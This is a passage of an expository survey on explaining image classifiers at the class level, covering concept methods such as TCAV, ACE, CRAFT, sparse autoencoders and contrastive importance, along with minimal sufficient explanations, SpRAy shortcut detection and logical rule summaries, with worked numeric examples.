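Producing a counterfactual takes many passes through the classifier, and the more natural-looking kinds also need another trained network. The user picks the new label, the target probability and the size of the penalties. Showing the most similar real picture with a different label takes much less computation and requires no editing. The picture always looks natural, but a collection may not contain a close match.

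### Training examples

An explanation can also point to the pictures the classifier learned from. The simplest method compares the photograph's features h with those of every training image and shows the closest matches. These matches show which pictures the network treats as similar to the photograph, but not whether those pictures influenced the prediction.

Influence functions address that question by estimating how the output would change if a training image had counted for more or had been absent. The calculation involves inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use a cheaper score. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is for a given image, and its gradient with respect to the weights determines how they should change. The score is the cosine of the angle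 between two such gradients:

score(training image, photograph) = cos(∇loss(training image), ∇loss(photograph))

If the two gradients point the same way, a small change to the weights that reduces the error on the training image also reduces it on the photograph. A negative score means the change would increase the error on the photograph. This typically happens when the network treats the two pictures as similar but they have different labels, so negative scores can help find mislabelled or misleading training images.

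Bacha and George then ask which part of the training image matters. They compute the gradient of the score with respect to that image's pixels and smooth it with SmoothGrad, which gives a heatmap on the training image rather than on the photograph. For one training image containing both a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the photograph showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog. The experiment used a ResNet-18 and a dataset of 20 object categories. A full comparison on ImageNet would need a gradient for each of nearly 1.3 million training images, with one number for every weight in the network. The method also requires the training data, which the classifier's developer may not release. The user still has to decide what counts as closeness or influence, and how many examples to show.

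## How is a whole class explained?

An attribution map explains a single image, so someone who wants to know what a classifier generally relies on for "cat" has to look through a few hundred maps and draw their own conclusions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that if the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, it is still unclear how much ears matter for the class. Class-level methods try to answer this directly, with a synthetic picture of the class, a score for a concept such as "stripes", or a list of concepts and their contributions.

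### Synthetic pictures

Feature visualisation searches for the picture that gives a class the highest possible score. It usually starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. The target can also be a single unit or a direction in one layer's activations. The search maximises

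S(husky) − λ × R(picture)

where R is a penalty on unnatural pictures and λ sets its strength. In the simplest version, R is the sum of the squared pixel values. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, a search without the penalty would never end, because doubling the picture doubles the score. With the penalty, it stops at x = w/(2λ), which is a picture of the weights.

Limiting the pixel values isn't enough for a deep network. Noise-like pictures vastly outnumber natural ones, and many of them get very high scores, so the search tends to end in fine speckle that is meaningless to people. Common remedies are to blur the picture between steps, shift it randomly, or search only among the outputs of an image generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) argues that relying on tricks has limited the method's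 use and made it hard to apply to deeper networks. The paper's alternative, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its crests fall). In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed and changes only the phases, so the search cannot fill the picture with strong speckle.

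The reader sees one or a few synthetic pictures, perhaps a jumble of pale eyes, muzzles and fur for "husky". The pictures have no numbers, so they don't show whether the eyes matter more than the fur, and they leave out whatever lowers the score. If the classifier treats either a face or a sledge harness as evidence, one run may show only the face. Regularisation also makes a classifier that responds to fine speckle look more sensible than it is, by keeping speckle out of the pictures.

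### Testing a concept chosen by the user

Kim and colleagues start instead from a question, such as whether stripes matter for "zebra". In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the user collects pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and a second set of random pictures. Software runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activations there and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped side.

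For each zebra picture, the method computes how the zebra score would respond to a tiny step along v:

sensitivity = (gradient of S(zebra) with respect to the layer's activations) · v

In a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. This is positive, so a little more "stripes" would raise the picture's score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have one, the score is 0.8. Only the signs matter, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10, and a TCAV score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra score.

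A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean much by itself. Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so random vectors score 0.5 on average. A single random vector can still score far from 0.5, because the 100 zebra pictures all share the same v and pictures of one class often have similar gradients. If the pictures were independent, like coin tosses, 80 out of 100 would be six standard deviations above the expected 50. In the extreme case, the layer just before the class scores, the gradient is w(zebra) for every picture, so any vector, even a random one, scores either 0 or 1.

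Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If four runs give 0.80, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79, the average is 0.80 and the runs agree, so stripes probably do matter. If they give 0.80, 0.15, 0.95 and 0.20, the scores vary widely around an average of 0.525, and the first run's 0.80 was an accident of the random pictures. The test can detect an effect but doesn't measure its size, so with 500 runs even an average of 0.52 could pass.

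In two widely used networks, the method confirmed that red matters for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras. Kim and colleagues also trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. The vector had captured something the example pictures shared, but not quite the idea the user had in mind, and a different set of examples could give a different vector.

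A TCAV result is a bar chart with one score for each concept, class and layer. It doesn't show how large a concept's effect is, or include concepts the user didn't test. For example, a user who tests only ears, muzzles and fur won't find out whether the classifier relies on snow.

### Concepts from clustered segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically, so people don't have to guess them. ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments can capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's usual input size and records the network's activations in a late layer. It then clusters the segments by these activations using k-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest of a fixed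 number of centres, and drops segments that fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept, and TCAV ranks the concepts by importance.

For "police van", the top concepts in an Inception-V3 network included the tyres and the police logo. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. They also pasted segments from a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network correctly labelled more than 80% of these collages.

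ACE gives the reader a ranked list of concepts, each illustrated by a handful of image segments. Its clean-up step discards rare patterns as unrelated to the class, such as grass that appears in only one police van picture, an example from Ghorbani and colleagues. But a rare pattern can still drive a few predictions, and those may well be the mistaken ones. ACE also puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows a dog's face against snow has to count as either face or snow.

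### Factorising the activations

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) sorts methods for finding concepts into two families, clustering and matrix factorisation. The second family allows mixtures. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and three crops from husky pictures produce these activations:

| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | [2, 0, 2] | 2 | 0 |
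| Snow | [0, 3, 0] | 0 | 3 |
| Face in snow | [2, 3, 2] | 2 | 3 |

Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a small number of concept vectors, and an amount of each for every crop, that reproduce the activations as closely as possible. Neither the vectors nor the amounts may be negative. Here two concepts are enough:

concept 1 = [1, 0, 1], concept 2 = [0, 1, 0]

The third row is 2 × [1, 0, 1] + 3 × [0, 1, 0] = [2, 3, 2], and the other rows work out exactly too. The scale is arbitrary, since [2, 0, 2] with half the amounts would do just as well. With the activations of all crops in a matrix A, the method minimises

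‖A − U Vᵀ‖², with every entry of U and V at least 0

where U holds the amounts and the columns of V are the concepts.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several concept methods minimise this same error and differ only in their constraints. K-means allows each crop only one concept. With two clusters, it would group the second and third crops around the centre [1, 3, 1] and lose the distinction between snow and a face in snow. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles but permits negative numbers. Applied to the table without first subtracting the average, it finds roughly [0.47, 0.75, 0.47] and [0.53, −0.66, 0.53]. These reproduce the rows perfectly, but the snow crop becomes 2.24 times the first concept minus 1.99 times the second, which is hard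 to read as a description of snow.

Real activations don't factorise exactly. On the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and replacing every activation with zero gives an error of 1. So the concepts leave out much of what the layer contains, and the missing part can change a class's score. For example, if a new crop has activations [2, 0, 1], the closest match using the two concepts above is 1.5 × [1, 0, 1] = [1.5, 0, 1.5]. For a class with weights [1, 0, −1], the original scores 1 and the reconstruction scores 0.

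The best-known method of this kind is *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). It takes random crops from pictures that the network assigned to the class, including those it misclassified, and factorises their activations into concepts and the amount of each concept in each crop. If a concept seems to mix several things, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network hasn't yet merged those things. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps the concepts fixed, calculates how much of each is present, and traces each one back to the pixels with an ordinary heatmap method.

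For "chain saw", CRAFT's concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people wear to shovel snow. A heatmap alone would have shown the important region but not its likeness to ski pants. The reader has to name the concepts, because CRAFT shows only the crops with the largest amounts of each concept, a heatmap for each and sometimes a synthetic picture. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, used MACO to make such pictures for concepts from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

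*Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) factorises heatmaps instead of activations. Its method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations, starts with a separate attribution map for each neuron, about 8,000 per picture in a ResNet-34. It discards the weaker maps to save computation and reduces the rest to ten by non-negative factorisation. Because a bird may face different ways in different pictures, the method matches features by the neurons involved instead of comparing the ten maps directly. It compares each of the ten with the neurons' own maps to get a profile of those neurons, then clusters the profiles across all the pictures of a species. This produced at most seven clusters per species, including one that showed a white patch on the wing in many different poses. Since the method groups many single-image explanations, it is also an explanation-level summary. The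 clustering removes outliers, and the size of a cluster does not measure how much the feature adds to the class score.

### Measuring a concept's importance

A concept can help describe a network's activations without influencing the label. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass, which may be prominent in the activations for a St Bernard but not crucial to the label. A concept's importance therefore has to be measured separately. The methods used for pixels also work here, except that they change the amount of a concept instead of a pixel and measure how the score changes.

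In the last layer the arithmetic is simple. If the features h are a mixture of concepts, then

S(c) = b(c) + sum over k of u(k) × (w(c) · v(k))

with u(k) the amount of concept k and v(k) its vector. Let the husky weights be [1, 0.5, 1] and the constant zero. One unit of "face" then adds 2 to the husky score, and one unit of "snow" adds 0.5. The crop with the face in the snow gets 2 × 2 = 4 from the face and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the snow, for a total of 5.5.

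Different measures summarize those two numbers differently. The gradient is 2 for the face and 0.5 for the snow, whatever the amounts. TCAV keeps only the gradient's sign, so both concepts score 1. Setting one amount to zero, as in occlusion, lowers the score by 4 for the face and 1.5 for the snow. CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, then uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the resulting variation in the score involves each concept. The face accounts for 4²/(4² + 1.5²), or 88%, and the snow for 12%. These shares would be the same if snow lowered the score by 1.5 instead of raising it, because Sobol indices ignore the direction of an effect.

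Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that, in the last layer, four methods all rank concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or add concepts one at a time. The methods are occlusion, Integrated Gradients, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the concept's amount. The proof depends on the score being a weighted sum, so it doesn't extend to earlier layers.

Averaging a concept's contributions over a class's pictures gives a class-level score, but this score combines two measures that Fel, Boutin and colleagues separate. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in a picture, and reliability is how often the network classifies those pictures correctly. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

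### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class, so "floor" may turn up under both "basketball" and "volleyball" with nothing to connect the two. A sparse autoencoder learns one large set of concepts for all classes. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, without labels, and it has two parts. The encoder turns the activations a into a longer list of feature amounts z, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

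z = max(0, W a + bias)

â = sum over k of z(k) × d(k)

Some versions also add a constant vector to the rebuilt activations. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of all z(k))

The first term gets smaller as the rebuilding gets more accurate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which every active feature increases, so the autoencoder learns to describe each picture with few features. The penalty also distorts the amounts. If a feature's true amount is 2 and its vector has length 1, the total loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives the amount as 2 − λ/2, or 1.8 when λ is 0.4. Many recent autoencoders avoid this distortion by keeping a fixed number of the largest amounts and setting the rest to zero.

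The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has numbers. The reason is a hypothesis called superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe as networks representing more features than they have neurons, in directions that are not at right angles. A layer with two numbers can hold three features if their vectors point 120 degrees apart:

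d(1) = (1, 0), d(2) = (−0.5, 0.87), d(3) = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with an amount of 2, the activations are (2, 0). An encoder that multiplies them by each vector gives 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves (2, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two features are both present with an amount of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the same encoder gives 0.5 for each, half the true amount. The arrangement works well only if few features are present at once, which is why sparsity is needed. PCA could not find these three directions because its directions must be at right angles, and a two-dimensional space has room for only two.

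For each feature, the reader sees the pictures or patches that activate it most and has to work out what they share. In a transformer, these patches can mislead because attention mixes information between them. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the patch with the highest activation may not contain whatever activated the feature. They trace the activation back to the pixels and show those instead.

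The explanation omits anything the decoder fails to rebuild, and some features never activate. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that having few, well-separated features is at most necessary for human-readable concepts, and not sufficient. An autoencoder by itself explains only a layer. Explaining a class also requires knowing how much each feature contributes to the class's score.

### Classifiers that decide through concepts

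When researchers extract concepts from a finished network, they have to estimate each concept's importance afterwards, because the network never uses the concepts. Other classifiers are built to make their decisions through concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) shows that the two approaches have much the same mathematical form, since both use non-negative amounts of a fixed set of concept vectors. However, the second kind of classifier cannot use any information that the concepts leave out.

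Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built such a classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting text receive similar lists of numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. To name a feature, they compared its decoder vector with CLIP's numbers for 20,000 common English words and took the closest word. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the feature amounts, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights small:

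S(c) = b(c) + sum over k of weight(c, k) × z(k)

Each term in the sum is one named concept's contribution to the score. To explain a class, Rao and colleagues average each concept's contribution over all the class's validation pictures and list the largest averages. In two pictures of a junkyard, "corrosion" contributed most in both, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other. If corrosion contributed 3 in each picture and the vehicle contributed 2, the averages over the two pictures would be 3 for corrosion, 1 for car and 1 for tractor. A list of all three would be accurate, although neither picture contained both vehicles.

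Classifying pictures through concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the classifier labelled 72.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Because the decision depends on the concepts, a user can switch some of them off. Rao and colleagues did this with a classifier whose training pictures showed land birds only on land and water birds only on water. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised accuracy for land birds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%.

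The concept names are less reliable than the sums. When Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridge" from the vocabulary, two bridge concepts were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. The explanation also starts only at CLIP's output, so it doesn't show how CLIP gets from the pixels to "corrosion". And because the method explains a newly trained classifier, it doesn't help someone understand one they already use.

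*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole route from pixels to score. It uses a B-cos network, which has no added constants. In the network's basic form, each unit multiplies its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between its inputs and its weights. For inputs of (4, 3) and weights of (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. With the cosine fixed at 0.96, the unit is a weighted sum to which each input contributes 2.304. A chain of such layers likewise reduces, for any given picture, to a single table of weights.

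Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder into this network and pass only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. For the last block of a ResNet-50, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, each treated as a concept. That is eight times the number of channels, and at most 16 features are active at each position. The class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the autoencoder sits several layers before the output. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. Each concept's activation is likewise an exact sum over pixels. The published contributions are for individual pictures, but averaging them over a class also gives a class-level explanation, because the averages add up to the average class score.

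Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than the concept contributed. In the small example, setting the second input to zero also changes the cosine, so the output falls from 4.608 to 1.44, a drop of 3.168, although the input's contribution was 2.304. However, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested removal on real networks and found that removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the scores faster than following gradient or Sobol rankings.

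Using the concepts lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without them. The reader sees a list of concepts with percentages, each with example pictures and a heatmap. Some entries will be hard to use. In earlier layers, a handful of concepts were active in every picture, and accuracy dropped sharply when they were removed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, in which case they would be important to every class without telling the reader anything about a particular one.

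### Concepts that separate two classes

Concept lists for single classes can hide what separates the classes, as with the husky and the malamute. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply Integrated Gradients to the difference between two class scores, with concept amounts in place of pixels and zero of every concept as the reference. They take the concepts from a non-negative factorisation of the last layer, where the result is simply

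importance(k) = u(k) × (w(A) − w(B)) · v(k)

Take the face in the snow again, with the husky weights as before and malamute weights of [1.1, 0, 1.1]:

| Concept | Contribution to husky | Contribution to malamute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The face is by far the largest contribution to "husky", but it slightly favours "malamute". The classifier chooses "husky" because of the snow.

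Visser and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between beagles and English foxhounds, which their ResNet-50 often confused. One of the ten beagle concepts counted strongly towards "foxhound", and another that was important for "beagle" in general did little to separate the two breeds. Many of the concepts raised the scores for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out. More of the concepts clearly counted towards "beagle" when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network seldom mistook for a beagle.

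For a class-level result, each concept's importance is averaged over many pictures, both with and without its sign. The two averages can differ a great deal. A concept that adds 1 to the difference between two classes' scores in half the pictures and subtracts 1 in the other half has a signed average of 0 and an unsigned average of 1. In a test of the rankings on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts for each pair changed the difference between the scores more than removing two random concepts did. It also changed the difference more than removing the two most important concepts for the class as a whole, most clearly when the removed concepts favoured the rival class.

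The reader sees a bar for each concept, pointing towards one class or the other, with example crops. The factorisation loses information, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the length of the bars and trust their order and direction more. The concepts come only from pictures assigned to the first class, so an explanation of why the network chose "beagle" may have no bar for a trait that only foxhounds have.

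## How are many single explanations combined into one account?

An explanation-level summary looks for what recurs among finished explanations of single images, whereas most concept methods start from a network's activations. Heatmaps are hard to combine this way because no two are identical, so someone has to decide when two of them represent the same reason. Sets of parts, such as "bed" or "lamp and curtain", are much easier to count.

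### Minimal sufficient explanations

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, explain a prediction with a set of image patches that is enough to produce it. They divide the photograph into 7 × 7 = 49 patches and hide everything outside a chosen set N. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation if

p(husky, only N visible) ≥ 0.9 × p(husky, whole photograph)

and no smaller set inside N passes the same test. "Minimal" means that the set has no spare patches. It need not be the smallest sufficient set in the picture, and one picture can have several.

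The toy classifier that recognises a husky by either eye has two such explanations, {left eye} and {right eye}, while a classifier that requires both eyes has only one, {left eye, right eye}. Shapley scores give each eye 0.5 in both cases, so the two classifiers would have the same heatmap even though covering one eye would change only the second classifier's answer.

With 49 patches there are about 563 trillion possible sets, so Shitole and colleagues use a beam search. It starts with the patches that an ordinary heatmap ranks highest, adds one patch at a time, and keeps only the best few sets at each step. If it keeps three sets and tries 15 additions to each, a step takes 45 runs of the classifier.

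The search was run on the ImageNet validation images using VGGNet, an older convolutional network. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, and ten patches cover about a fifth of the picture. Ten patches chosen by Grad-CAM were enough for only about half.

It is less clear how often an image has several explanations. With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image that share no patches, and 4.51 if two explanations may share one patch. But in their breakdown by image, 79% of images have one non-overlapping explanation, 15% have two and 3% have three or four. The remaining 3% would need more than 20 each for the average to reach 1.87. The figures support the claim that some images have several separate explanations, but not that a typical image has two.

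Shitole and colleagues combine several explanations in a structured attention graph. They pick three minimal sufficient explanations that overlap as little as possible and place them at the top. Under each one, they show the sets of patches that remain after deleting a single patch, along with the classifier's confidence for each set. They continue down the graph, deleting one patch at a time, until the confidence falls below 40%. In a user study, the graph helped people predict the classifier's behaviour.

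Suppose a classifier is 99% confident that a photograph shows a goldfinch, and 95% confident when shown only the head, wing and tail. Removing the tail lowers its confidence to 88%, while removing the head instead lowers it to 35%, so the head matters far more than the tail in this combination. The graph would continue below "head and wing" but stop at "wing and tail".

### Letting people name the parts

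Patches are identified only by position, so patch 17 can show different things in different photographs. Counting reasons across images requires common names for the parts. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues asked people to supply these names.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a small explanation network attached to a bird classifier. The layer to be explained had 4,096 numbers, too many for anyone to name. The network compresses them to five features for each species and predicts the species' score as a weighted sum of those features. If it were trained only to reproduce the score, it could use the score itself as a feature, which would explain nothing. Training therefore also requires the features to rebuild part of the original layer, and penalises features that overlap. For 11 of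 the 12 species in the naming study, the compressed version was exactly as accurate as the original, and for the green jay it was slightly more accurate.

For each picture, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues kept the fewest features that together made up at least 90% of the evidence for the species. If three features contribute 6, 3.5 and 0.5, the first two are enough, because they account for 95% of the total. Each feature they kept got its own heatmap. The average number of heatmaps per picture ranged from 1.2 to 2.9, depending on the species.

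Five annotators then sorted the heatmaps of each species into groups and gave the groups names such as "eye" or "closed wing". They could leave out heatmaps that made no sense to them, and for most species they left out roughly 20% to 40%. Some of the omitted heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear part of the background, which may indicate a problem with the classifier. Most pictures had at least one named heatmap, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the pictures had all their heatmaps named.

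The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps to name. For each pair of annotators, on average, 79% of the heatmaps named by at least one were named by both. To compare the groups, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from the other. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one annotator's group could match several of the other's, such as "wing" with both "open wing" and "body".

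The names agreed less well than the groups. When groups were matched one to one, their names were equivalent for 57% of the heatmaps. For 98%, the names were either equivalent or one included the other, as "wing" includes "open wing". The names are therefore best read alongside the example pictures.

Once the groups have names, software can count how often each combination explains a decision. In one annotator's summary, "eye" alone explained the decisions for 45 of the 51 pictures of the black-capped vireo, or 88%. No single reason dominated for the crested auklet, where "crown", "wing" and the combination of "beak" and "wing" each explained the decisions for 25% of the pictures. The vireo result might reassure an ornithologist if the eye is distinctive enough to identify the species, or worry them if it isn't.

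The groups people made also corrected a weakness in the compressed features, which was that one feature could mix different patterns. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a feature for the downy woodpecker that highlighted the red spot on the heads of males but a different area on females. If either of two patterns is enough for the label and they rarely occur together, a single feature can stand for either one without any loss of accuracy. Such mixing was common in the naming study, where between 37% and 77% of the named heatmaps, depending on the species, belonged to the most common concept for their feature.

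In 2021, the Oregon State team repeated the exercise with two recognition tasks. Participants again needed only a few concepts, and their global explanations showed significant agreement. Both studies tested whether people can produce such a summary, so they don't establish that reading one helps someone understand the classifier better.

The team had tested the heatmaps of the compressed features differently, by asking non-experts to tell five similar kinds of gull apart. Accuracy was 56% without the heatmaps and 72% with them. On four categories of breast cancer cells, the heatmaps made no difference, because participants quickly learned to do the task almost as well as the network. The gull result is good evidence that the features can teach people about gulls, but participants were labelling birds rather than predicting the network's output.

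### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, developed a clustering method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums.

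SpRAy makes a relevance-propagation heatmap for every picture of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links those that resemble each other. It then puts the links in a matrix, with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two heatmaps are linked. The matrix's eigenvalues show how many groups there are. If five heatmaps form a group of three and a group of two, with every possible link inside the groups and none between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real groups have some links between them, so most of the zeros become small positive numbers, and the user looks for a sudden jump to larger ones.

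Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to photographs of horses from a widely used collection, with an older type of classifier that wasn't a deep network. It found four groups of heatmaps:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other equipment for riding
- a source tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in the corner, and nobody had noticed that it was distinctive of horse pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture considerably weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than the clusters alone, which show only where the heatmaps are bright.

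SpRAy also found a problem in a deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square pictures, so software had filled in the borders of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

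*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections. It uses the jump in the eigenvalues to rank classes for inspection and plots the heatmaps as points on a plane so people can look for clusters by eye. The workflow is still in use, and the January 2026 paper *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs that carry it out.

Because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, it works best when a shortcut is always in the same place. This is probably why the source tag formed two groups, one for each picture shape. A watermark that moved between pictures might not form a group at all. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) criticises the assumption of a fixed position, and groups maps of the shortcut's own contribution instead.

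Rare patterns are another difficulty. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label training pictures by whether they contained a shortcut, so that other methods could correct the classifier. SpRAy performed poorly when features were complex or when very few pictures lacked the shortcut. In the second case, there may be too few exceptions to form a cluster. Even so, the only other broadly suitable method Delzer and Bender knew of was labelling by hand.

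### Logical rules

If each explanation is a set of named objects, the summary can be a rule. Suppose a classifier labels five photographs "bedroom". For three of them the minimal sufficient explanation is {bed}, and for the other two it is {lamp, curtain}. Joining the sets with "or" gives

bedroom: bed (60%) or (lamp and curtain) (40%)

The rule is in disjunctive normal form, which means it is a series of "and" groups joined by "or". It is also monotone, because no group requires an object to be absent.

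A photograph of a hotel lobby with a lamp, a curtain and no bed would test the rule, which predicts that the classifier will label the lobby "bedroom". If it does, the rule has correctly predicted a mistake. If the classifier labels it "hotel lobby" instead, the rule is wrong as a general description of when the classifier outputs "bedroom", though it still correctly summarises the original five photographs.

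Blurring everything in the lobby except the lamp and the curtain would help show why the rule failed. If the bedroom score is still high, the two objects count as evidence for a bedroom here too, and something else, perhaps a reception desk, gave "hotel lobby" an even higher score. If it is low, this lamp and curtain don't have the same effect as the bedroom ones, and the words "lamp" and "curtain" are too broad. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) warns that one explanation may hold for several classes, so a set of such explanations can't replace the classifier.

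Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022), in *POEM*, look for simple patterns such as "if bed then bedroom", which applies when a picture contains a bed and the network attends to it. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, build full rules from minimal sufficient explanations. They use photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects, but suggest that segmentation software could do this. For each photograph, a beam search finds sets of objects that preserve at least 95% of the class score when everything else is blurred. A greedy procedure then picks the set that explains the most photographs, removes those photographs, and repeats until none are left.

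Their rule for "bedroom", limited to sets that explain at least 3% of the photographs, was as follows:

| Objects | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" means the same as "bed", so the second line would be redundant. Vasu and colleagues keep it because the bed alone didn't preserve 95% of the score in those photographs. The table therefore counts explanations. It isn't a rule for classifying new photographs by the objects they contain, because the line for "wall" would then make almost every indoor scene a bedroom.

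Vasu and colleagues tested the rules on photographs they had not used to build them. A rule with 20 sets of objects explained about 85% of the decisions. When the researchers removed every object in an image's explanations, VGG-19, a convolutional network, kept on average 11% of its original score, and a vision transformer kept 31%. The explanations therefore missed more of the evidence that the transformer used.

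Separate rules for each class can overlap, as the hotel lobby shows. Vasu and colleagues therefore also make one ordered list for all classes, in which the first matching entry decides the label. The procedure favours entries that make few errors and, among those, entries that cover the most photographs. For the transformer, the list matched 75.7% of the classifier's decisions on scenes, but only 53.5% on a collection with labelled parts of objects. The 75.7% already measures agreement with the classifier, including its mistakes, so it needs no adjustment for accuracy. Vasu and colleagues nevertheless divide it by the classifier's accuracy of about 90% and conclude that the list explains about 85% of its behaviour. They did not test the rules or the list on people.

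### Asking questions about the rules

A rule with dozens of object sets for every class is hard to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) builds on the rules above. It stores the single-image explanations in a database and lets people ask about them in plain language. A language model translates the question into a database query, based on 24 templates. The system runs the query and returns a short answer with figures and example pictures.

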